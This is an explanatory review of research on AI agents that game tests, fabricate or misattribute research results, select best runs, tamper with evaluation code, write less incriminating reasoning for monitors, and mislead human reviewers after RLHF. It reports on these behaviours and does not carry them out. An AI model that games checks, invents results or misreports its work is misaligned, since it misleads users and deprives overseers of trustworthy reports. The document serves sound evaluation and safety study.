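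Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks. Telling the model during training that gaming was allowed greatly reduced the other misconduct, while strict warnings against gaming made it worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to game does not come to associate gaming with wrongdoing in general. The experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to game, but because the researchers supplied the hints, it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training leads to gaming.

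Work from 2026 suggests that the habit of gaming tests may spread less widely to other behavior. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an August study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. This model gamed many kinds of test, but on tasks with no test, benchmark or grader, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and helped only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

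Both Anthropic studies found that a model trained on faulty tests can learn to game other tests. Their results differ on whether the model also becomes less trustworthy outside of tests, perhaps because the studies started with different models and used different training environments. Even the milder result is serious for people who use coding agents, because visible tests are a normal part of programming.

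Khursheed and colleagues tested whether teaching a model good principles beforehand would prevent it from learning to game the tests. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. After reinforcement learning in coding environments with exploitable tests, its rate of gaming rose from 3 to 38 per cent on the contest problems in *ImpossibleBench*, but only slightly on repository tasks.

The researchers also trained copies of the model to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming any evaluation, before giving them the same reinforcement learning. The copies still learned to game coding tests. Rewarding them for following the rules during reinforcement learning did not reduce the gaming, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of it than they did with the original model.

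The rule did have some lasting effect on tasks unlike those in training. In one such task, the model is asked for a thank-you note and told that its score depends on how many grateful phrases the note contains. The copies still gamed such prompts less often than the original model did. A general principle may therefore survive where the reward never contradicts it, but fail where developers train the model on flawed tests. The experiment used one small model, so larger ones might behave differently.

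Khursheed and colleagues also qualify Anthropic's finding about permission. They cite Jose and Stastny (2026), who found that training a model on documents that presented gaming as acceptable did not prevent wider misconduct once the model had learned to game. Permission may need to accompany the training tasks themselves.

### Are newer models gaming less?

In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Comparisons from 2026 mostly show newer models cheating less. The table's Claude figures come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, and its GPT figures come from OpenAI's system card.

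| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same problems, with a prompt against gaming | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Attacks on the forbidden system in ExploitGym | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Minor misconduct of any kind on ordinary internal coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.46% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.62% |

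Prompts that discourage gaming do not help every model on every task. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, such a prompt cut Claude Mythos Preview's gaming rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6 per cent) than without it (24.0 per cent).

Only the last row of the table concerns ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last request and had both models write a new final turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor classified any misconduct by type and severity. Minor misconduct fell by 30 per cent, and OpenAI lists gaming among the types that became less common.

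This is the best available evidence that gaming on ordinary tasks is falling, but the percentages cover many kinds of misconduct, including overstated confidence, so the rate of gaming alone must be lower than 13.62 per cent. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be under evaluation in 9.6 per cent of these runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. To check whether this mattered for more serious misconduct, OpenAI left out runs in which either model showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer cases than Sol.

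The monitor's reliance on the model's written reasoning to judge misconduct is a harder problem. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing misconduct. This problem affects the experiment in ExploitGym less, because an attack on a forbidden system is visible in the model's actions.

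The comparison also starts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the record rate of cheating in METR's evaluation. A drop from that level does not show that cheating has declined steadily over several generations of models.

Independent figures from late 2026 differ widely between developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the score 0.8 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1 per cent of the time. The rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

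This set of scenarios is too small to establish how often any of these models games a user's tests. But models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, which shows that highly capable models don't necessarily game tests often. Differences in how developers train their models are a more likely explanation for the ranking than capability alone, though Gray Swan's comparison did not test this.

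Less gaming also does not guarantee that an agent reports its work fully. In tasks OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks it had not run. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, though the two behaved similarly on most tests of conduct.

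## Do research agents report sound results or only plausible ones?

Users can run the code a coding agent writes, so they often find its faults eventually. A research agent instead produces a claim, such as "the new method cuts errors by 12 per cent", which readers can check only by tracing the figure through the agent's code and logs or by repeating the experiment. Most readers do neither. A paper can look complete even if the agent never ran the experiment, because a language model can write a plausible table of results as easily as a plausible introduction.

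### Four routes to a false result

Suppose the standard method and an agent's new method both score 80 on a benchmark. The agent could still report 84 for its own method in at least four ways.

| How the agent got 84 | What its files contain | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It invented the number | No result of 84 | Searching the files for the number |
| It took the number from a run on easier data | 84, but for the easier data | Matching the number to its run |
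| It changed the scoring program | 84, for the right method and data | Scoring the output again with the original program |
| It ran the method many times and reported the best run | 84, among many lower results | Reading the results of every run |

Selective reporting is hard to spot in a finished paper because the reported score is real and comes from the right experiment. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will on average score 2.3 points above the method's mean, and the best of twenty will score 3.7 points above.

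### Inventing results after a failed run

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or unvalidated results in about 80 per cent of cases. The figure comes from one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten tasks. To keep the work manageable, the researchers chose these ten from the benchmark's 201 research tasks, which come from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences. Two language models with access to the code and logs judged that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of the ten tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate for this agent could be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

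The logs show that the agent's program crashed or lacked software it needed, and the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. It did this even when it was instructed not to fabricate results. Many coding agents behaved similarly on impossible tests.

Ten human experts also reviewed papers from the benchmark. They caught some invented results because the numbers made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. The judges caught more because they could read the logs. Papers can evidently be clear without being sound. When three models each wrote full papers on the ten tasks, the judges' average scores were 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for clarity, but only 3.3 to 4.1 for soundness.

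### Three agents in thirteen fields

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model by late 2026, and testing one agent can't show how much agents differ. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three newer agents write papers in 13 fields of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. Each agent made three attempts per field, producing 117 papers in total. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with the agent's code and results.

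| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that contradict their own code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too small experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Papers that leave out planned work | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

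Zhang and colleagues call the first two rows "fabricated results", a term they use for wrong training settings and wrong publication details in references as well as for invented numbers. The 77 per cent for Kimi Code is therefore not the share of its papers with invented data, although the researchers did find invented results and comparisons with methods the agent had never run.

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them, which left a large gap between plan and results to fill when it wrote the paper. Codex planned the fewest and described them accurately, but two-fifths of its papers had too little evidence, and it presented many as pilot studies. When the researchers gave Codex more computing power, in the form of eight faster graphics chips, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

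These faults were much less visible to a reviewer who saw only the paper. An automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45. It gave human papers submitted to a leading conference an average of 5.34 if they had been rejected and 5.59 if they had been accepted. Reviewing agents that could also inspect the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 lower. The drop was half as large for Codex's papers. The two kinds of review also used different reviewers and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

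### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A contradiction between a paper and its files can mean that the agent invented a number or that it copied the wrong one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines which is more common. It uses papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 follow-ups, and only 21 passed its integrity checks.

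Most failures came from a mismatch between the paper and the work behind it. The judge found that the paper's description did not match the code in 52 per cent of checks, and that numbers could not be traced to recorded results in 38 per cent. It found results written directly into the code in only 1 per cent. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

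The researchers then examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, 158 matched the results they were meant to represent, and 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were not in the files, though the agent may have calculated some of them without saving them. When the sample was weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, about four in five unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

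In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation from another experiment as its method's error. In another, the result reported for the proposed method came from the standard method it was supposed to beat. One agent reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

Searching the files for a reported number misses nearly all such mistakes. In the two samples, this check accepted 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words in the label and location of the stored result, E:

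score = (words shared by C and E) / √(words in C or E × words in C).

If the paper's sentence has six relevant words, the stored result has four, and the two share three, the score is 3/√(7 × 6), or 0.46. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten slightly different numbers in the same sentence. The second condition guards against chance matches. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correctly reported. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also correct, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misreporting.

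Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to poor record-keeping rather than invention. That is plausible, but they sampled only numbers with a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent. A false claim to have run ten repetitions contains none of these, so the sample can't show how often agents claimed work they had not done. An agent may also have reported a number from the wrong run because it looked better, not by mistake. Researchers could check this, because mistakes should weaken an agent's conclusion about as often as they strengthen it.

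Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity checks, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's, four of Claude Opus 5.5's and none from the other six agents. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which could have biased the results towards its own papers. However, the certifying program, which uses no language model, certified 76 per cent of Astra's numbers (from only four papers) and 63 per cent of Sol's, against 8 to 17 per cent for the other agents. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, assessed a sample of 30 papers and also ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's and the open-weight models, but it passed 12 of them, while the official judge had passed six. The ranking of the developers is therefore better supported than any single pass rate.

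### Tampering and selection

There is less evidence on the other two routes. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), one of the studies Alfaqeeh and colleagues review, found that when agents had the opportunity, they tampered with evaluation code or used test data they should not have seen. As with the coding benchmarks, this doesn't show how common tampering is in ordinary work.

The same review describes a case of selective reporting in *InnovationEval*, an October 2026 evaluation from Epoch AI. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the disallowed selection. On *Into the Unknown*, the judge found selective reporting only 5 per cent of the time. The rate may depend heavily on the task, since selection helps most when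 an agent can easily repeat an experiment and the score rewards small gains.

### Accurate reports that experts still rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide the main contrary case. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have shifted from what is expected. The agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results.

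Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for its experiments and full internet access. It could delegate parts of its work to subagents, which are other copies of the model that report back. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The research team fixed one bug in the program running the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

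Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to strengthen their case. The agents began with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence went against them. In the persona study, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. In the other study, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent then checked the statistics and found an error. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result. Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to cherry-pick results or run analyses until one looked significant.

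The subagents were less reliable. Five times, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent caught the problem before it reached the final paper. The main agent had been told to check its subagents' work, so these cases don't show that it would have done so unprompted.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The main reason was the choice of experiments. The agents started with sensible ideas, some of them close to the authors' own first approaches, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. Since each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, it ended up with its least interesting one. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their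 model budget unspent.

A small experiment can lead to a wrong conclusion even if every reported number is correct. Suppose a new method really raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, and an agent tests the old and new methods on separate sets of 50 examples. With samples this small, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in five. In the other four, the agent could honestly report that it found no significant improvement, but it would be wrong to conclude that the method doesn't work. The author who reviewed the table-data paper objected to a similar inference. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could.

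Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents report their work accurately. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the study's leaders were already known to doubt that AI research would soon automate itself. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data study with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program and got a similar result. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, again from experiments that were too small.

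Claude Opus 4.8 also took part in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its 15 papers passed the integrity checks and the certifying program could confirm only 8 per cent of its numbers. The model may have reported more carefully in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where it had days to work and instructions to check its subagents. But the two teams also looked for different things. Kirgis and colleagues searched for deception, and could easily have missed a standard deviation reported as an average. Their finding is good evidence that the agents did not try to mislead, but weaker evidence that every number was right.

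*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a smaller and more favourable case. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about social problems, and Fujimura published all five consecutive runs rather than only the best ones. In every run, a second agent recomputed the first draft's results from the saved records. It found problems of interpretation, which the first agent then corrected. AI reviewers that read only the finished papers rated them at or near the standard of a conference workshop, but this kind of review missed many faults in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

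### When the target is a number

In some research, a program can measure progress towards the goal, which makes it much harder for agents to invent results. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers tested whether agents could find better ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and submitted the model. A separate program then measured the model's behaviour on three to five benchmarks.

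On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, counted as 0.5. The agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is calculated from their product. A method that achieved 0.9, 0.3 and 0 on three benchmarks would therefore score zero, while one that achieved 0.4 on each would score 0.4, even though both have the same ordinary average. This prevented an agent from succeeding by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

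The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and for each behaviour the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers also audited the models with Petri, which tests a model's conduct in simulated conversations. The chosen methods improved behaviour in almost every comparison, and the audit results improved as the agents' benchmark scores rose. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

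For these behaviours, raising the measured scores also improved conduct that the agents were not measuring. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because the gains did not generalise when the researchers had agents improve only one. This fits the earlier example of a student whose teacher grades both homework and the test, since a trick that raises one score may do nothing for the others.

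However, methods with equal scores could still lead to different behavior. In two extra runs, the researchers required the agents to find more original methods. These did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the audits the new method was much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

The researchers also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the research agent. The trained model scored 65 per cent on the audit, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to improve the audit score, so the result doesn't show that the gains extend to anything else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they did not test whether gains in any of their experiments would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

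A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. A separate program measured every model, so the agents could not invent results and most often cheated by selection instead. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that it would pass review. Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three for its behaviour.

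Few research questions have such a measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to deceive are likely to produce convincing research with systematic errors that nobody notices. Deciding what a set of results means is often the hard step, and no benchmark scores it. The two rejected papers partly support this concern, though the experts did notice the errors in them.

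### Does the reward cause the fabrication?

In theory, reinforcement learning could teach an agent to invent results. Suppose a reviewer gives a convincing paper a score of S, an honest report of a failed experiment a score of F and a paper with detected fabrication zero. If the reviewer detects fabrication with probability d, then after a failed experiment inventing results earns more on average when

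(1 − d) × S > F.

With S = 6 and F = 2, fabrication raises the expected score if the reviewer catches it less than two-thirds of the time. A reviewer who sees only the text is unlikely to catch it that often. Training on such scores would encourage fabrication for the same reason that training on faulty tests encourages special-casing.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that Claude Code had learned to value output that looks complete and free of errors. Like Zhang and colleagues, Alfaqeeh and colleagues, and Kirgis and colleagues, they observed finished agents and did not vary the agents' training. The large differences between agents therefore show that fabrication is not inevitable, but they do not show what causes it.

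Language models may also invent results because they learn from published papers, which nearly always contain them. A model that has just written the heading "Results" will then tend to continue with numbers, whether or not it has any. The task can make this more likely by demanding a paper and leaving no way to report that the experiment failed. Misattributed numbers may have a simpler cause, since an agent that has produced thousands of results over several hours can easily mix them up.

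GPT-5.6 Sol also counts against a simple link between gaming tests and fabricating results. It cheated at a record rate in METR's tests, but it had the second-highest number of passes in the integrity checks of *Into the Unknown* and reported a negative result in the repeat of the table-data study. Gaming tests may not carry over to written research, or cheating may have offered less benefit in these research tasks.

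An experiment could separate the effects of the reward and the task. Researchers would train two copies of a model to write papers, one with a reviewer that reads only the text and one with a reviewer that also reads the logs. They would give both copies experiments that are certain to crash and count how often each one reports results anyway. Running half of these trials with an explicit option to submit a failure report would show how much of the fabrication comes from the demand for a finished paper.

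## Does a reviewer's approval track quality better than tests do?

A reviewer can judge things that tests don't measure, and METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. A programmer reading the four sorting functions that passed the same three tests would reject the special-cased one at once and probably object to the unreadable one. But the programmer might not notice that the plausible one removes duplicates, which a hidden test could catch.

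Approval is still a proxy for quality. The reviewer usually sees only the finished product, has limited time and may respond to how well the work is presented. Reviewers are also inconsistent. Those maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of patches their own projects had already merged. An agent trained to win approval could learn to do better work or to make its mistakes harder to see.

### Training on human approval

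Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes approval the training target. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects the people who judge a model's answers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reviewers then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The reviewers had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could also write their own tests and run the programs.

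| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chat ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Each question had two possible answers, so reviewers with an error rate of 58.5 per cent did worse than random guessing.

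The programming experiment had too few human ratings to use as the reward, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's tests (34 on average). They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. Although reviewers could run the code, their verdicts correlated more strongly with passing those two tests (0.59) than with correctness, measured as passing all the tests (0.49).

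After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, although it had never seen those tests. The original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer tried but 26.8 per cent of the full test suite, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

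When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests, its work improved and its mistakes misled reviewers far less often. A thorough test suite was therefore a better training target than an imitation of a hurried reviewer.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this evidence. They reviewed the code and attributed a significant part of the findings to major bugs. In the question-answering experiments, the code cut the passages so short that more than 85 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, a model can still learn to be persuasive but not to be correct. When the researchers fixed the problems in one experiment and repeated it, they found no support for the original claims. However, they do not dispute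 that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

The figures for questions are therefore unreliable. The repeat did not cover the programming experiment, but that experiment's reward was much narrower than a developer would normally choose. It shows what can happen when training targets a check as limited as two easy tests, not what RLHF usually does.

Approval has also caused problems in a released product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. It also cites research in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. A coding agent trained on such preferences might praise a user's flawed design instead of questioning it.

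### When the reviewer is a model

Expert reviewers are expensive, so developers of research agents often use language models instead. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, proposes an improvement, runs experiments until the results beat the original, and writes a new paper. A writing agent then revises the draft in response to comments from AI reviewers.

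The reviewer sometimes asked for more ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters. The writing agent often invented them, and the review score rose. The reviewer saw only the paper, so it couldn't reliably detect the fabrication. The chance of detection, d in the earlier formula for when fabrication is worthwhile, was therefore close to zero.

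Miyai and colleagues then told the agent not to invent data or results. It still tended to do so until they also gave it a clear, detailed summary of the real experiments. Even with both measures, the finished papers described some minor experiments that had never taken place.

The system produced 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers. One of the researchers checked them against the code and results to choose the best of each six. For one starting paper, the chosen version had a review score of 6 out of 10. Others scored 6.25 and 6.5 but contained more false numbers and claims. This is only a handful of papers, but in this case best-of-n sampling by review score would have picked a less accurate one.

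Model judges can also reward length. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Singhal and others trained a language model against a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The language model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are verbose, and a reward model trained on human ratings may copy this preference. Both studies predate current models, so the bias may be weaker now. But a research agent can easily add pages, and an extra section of analysis makes a paper look more thorough even if the analysis is unsound.

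At one conference, AI reviewers could judge whether reported work would be important, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had done it. Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of their system to Agents4Science, where the reviewers are language models. The conference rejected the papers, and the reviewers criticised their small improvements, limited novelty and lack of comparisons with other methods. Miyai and colleagues accepted these criticisms as fair. However, the reviewers also praised the comprehensive ablation studies, and the researchers often found invented results in ablations.

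### Approval when output doubles

In software companies, a colleague's approval is a common condition for adding a change to the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. (The researchers' main estimate of the part due to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times.)

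The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of changes merged fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

Review changed much more.

| Share of changes with | At the start | At the end |
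|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 afterwards. At the rates in the table, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with no written human comment rose from 61 to about 245.

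These figures show that approval had become easier to get, so the flat merge rate is nearly useless as evidence of quality. Reverts are more informative because they happen after approval, but someone still has to notice the fault. If 4 per cent of changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, they revert 2 per cent of changes. If the faulty share doubles to 8 per cent and people notice only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2 per cent.

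He and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Developers may use AI for safer changes, the growing number of changes dilutes the revert rate, and neither reverts nor follow-up fixes capture every defect or show how easy the code is to maintain. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. This is reasonable because users will usually notice a fault that stops the product working, even if a reviewer approved the change carelessly. The evidence reveals much less about subtle errors and readability.

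One result could point to lower quality. By April 2026, AI use had raised the number of bug fixes per developer to an estimated 2.6 times what it would otherwise have been, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers could not tell because they had no records of the bugs themselves.

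Many changes elsewhere also receive no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the study period, about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI had a human review, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by people and AI were closed without explicit review. A merge may therefore show only that nobody objected to the change.

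### What happens to approved changes later

Following changes after approval tests more directly whether approval tracks quality. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied 6,774 merged changes written by five coding agents in popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They looked for bug fixes within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each fix repaired a fault in the original change, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones.

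Of the approved changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9 per cent had a possible fix and 4.5 per cent had a confirmed one. The odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes in the same projects over the same period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Most approved changes therefore needed no known repair within a month, though approval was a somewhat less reliable sign of quality for agents' work than for people's.

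Part of the difference may come from repairs being easier. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6 per cent of the confirmed fixes. If a repair takes only one more request, people may fix small faults that they would otherwise leave. The count also misses faults that nobody noticed, that took longer than 30 days to fix, or that were fixed in a different file.

The amount of review did little to predict which changes would need fixing. Across all projects, the changes that later needed a fix had slightly shorter reviews and fewer review comments. Within a single project, review time made no significant difference, but changes with ten times as many review comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably get more comments and contain more bugs. These comparisons can't show how many faults reviewers prevented, because a fault corrected during review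 never appears in the merged code.

Kraishan (2026) reports in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that 6.1 per cent of merged changes by OpenAI's Codex were reverted within 90 days, compared with 14.5 per cent of those by Devin and 11.5 per cent of those by people. The other three agents had rates close to the human one. Yet Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes, at 5.5 per cent, in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which used the same public collection of changes.

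The study of fixes is more reliable than Kraishan's, which counted any revert affecting the file that a change had edited most, without confirming that it reversed that change. The drop from 22.9 to 4.5 per cent in the study of fixes shows how misleading a shared file can be as evidence. In addition, at least 45 per cent of Kraishan's Codex changes came from projects that supplied no human changes for comparison, so the difference may partly reflect the projects. Both studies end in July 2025, so they do not cover the agents of 2026.

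Approval can also depend on things other than the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents tried to make programs faster. The best predictor of whether a project merged such a change was how it had treated agents' earlier changes. The researchers detected no difference between the tests and speed measurements included with merged changes and those included with rejected ones. A project that usually accepts agents' work may merge a poor change that another project would reject.

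### Does access to the code and logs help?

Miyai and colleagues found the reported experiments that were never run by checking the papers against the code and result files. As in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, these faults were hard to see in the papers alone.

Outside reviewers often can't check whether a reported run took place. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a reviewer can see only what an experiment should have done.

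Being able to run the code is also of limited use if the reviewer doesn't have enough time. The reviewers in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues could run every program, but they still approved 47.9 per cent of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. The full test suite rejected all of those programs. A thorough set of hidden tests is therefore likely to track correctness better than a quick review, even when the reviewer can run the code, though someone still has to read the code to judge its readability.

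Some errors can be caught only by a reader who knows the field. In one project by Miyai and colleagues, the task was to distinguish images of familiar kinds of object from images of unfamiliar kinds. The evaluation program processed the two groups in separate batches, and the agent's new method adjusted each image's score using statistics from its whole batch. Those statistics therefore carried information about the right answer, and the measured performance rose without any real improvement. Comparing the paper with its logs would not expose this error, because the reported number did come from the experiment. Miyai and colleagues say that a human expert would recognise the mistake immediately, but their system often arrived at invalid solutions of this kind while trying to raise its score.

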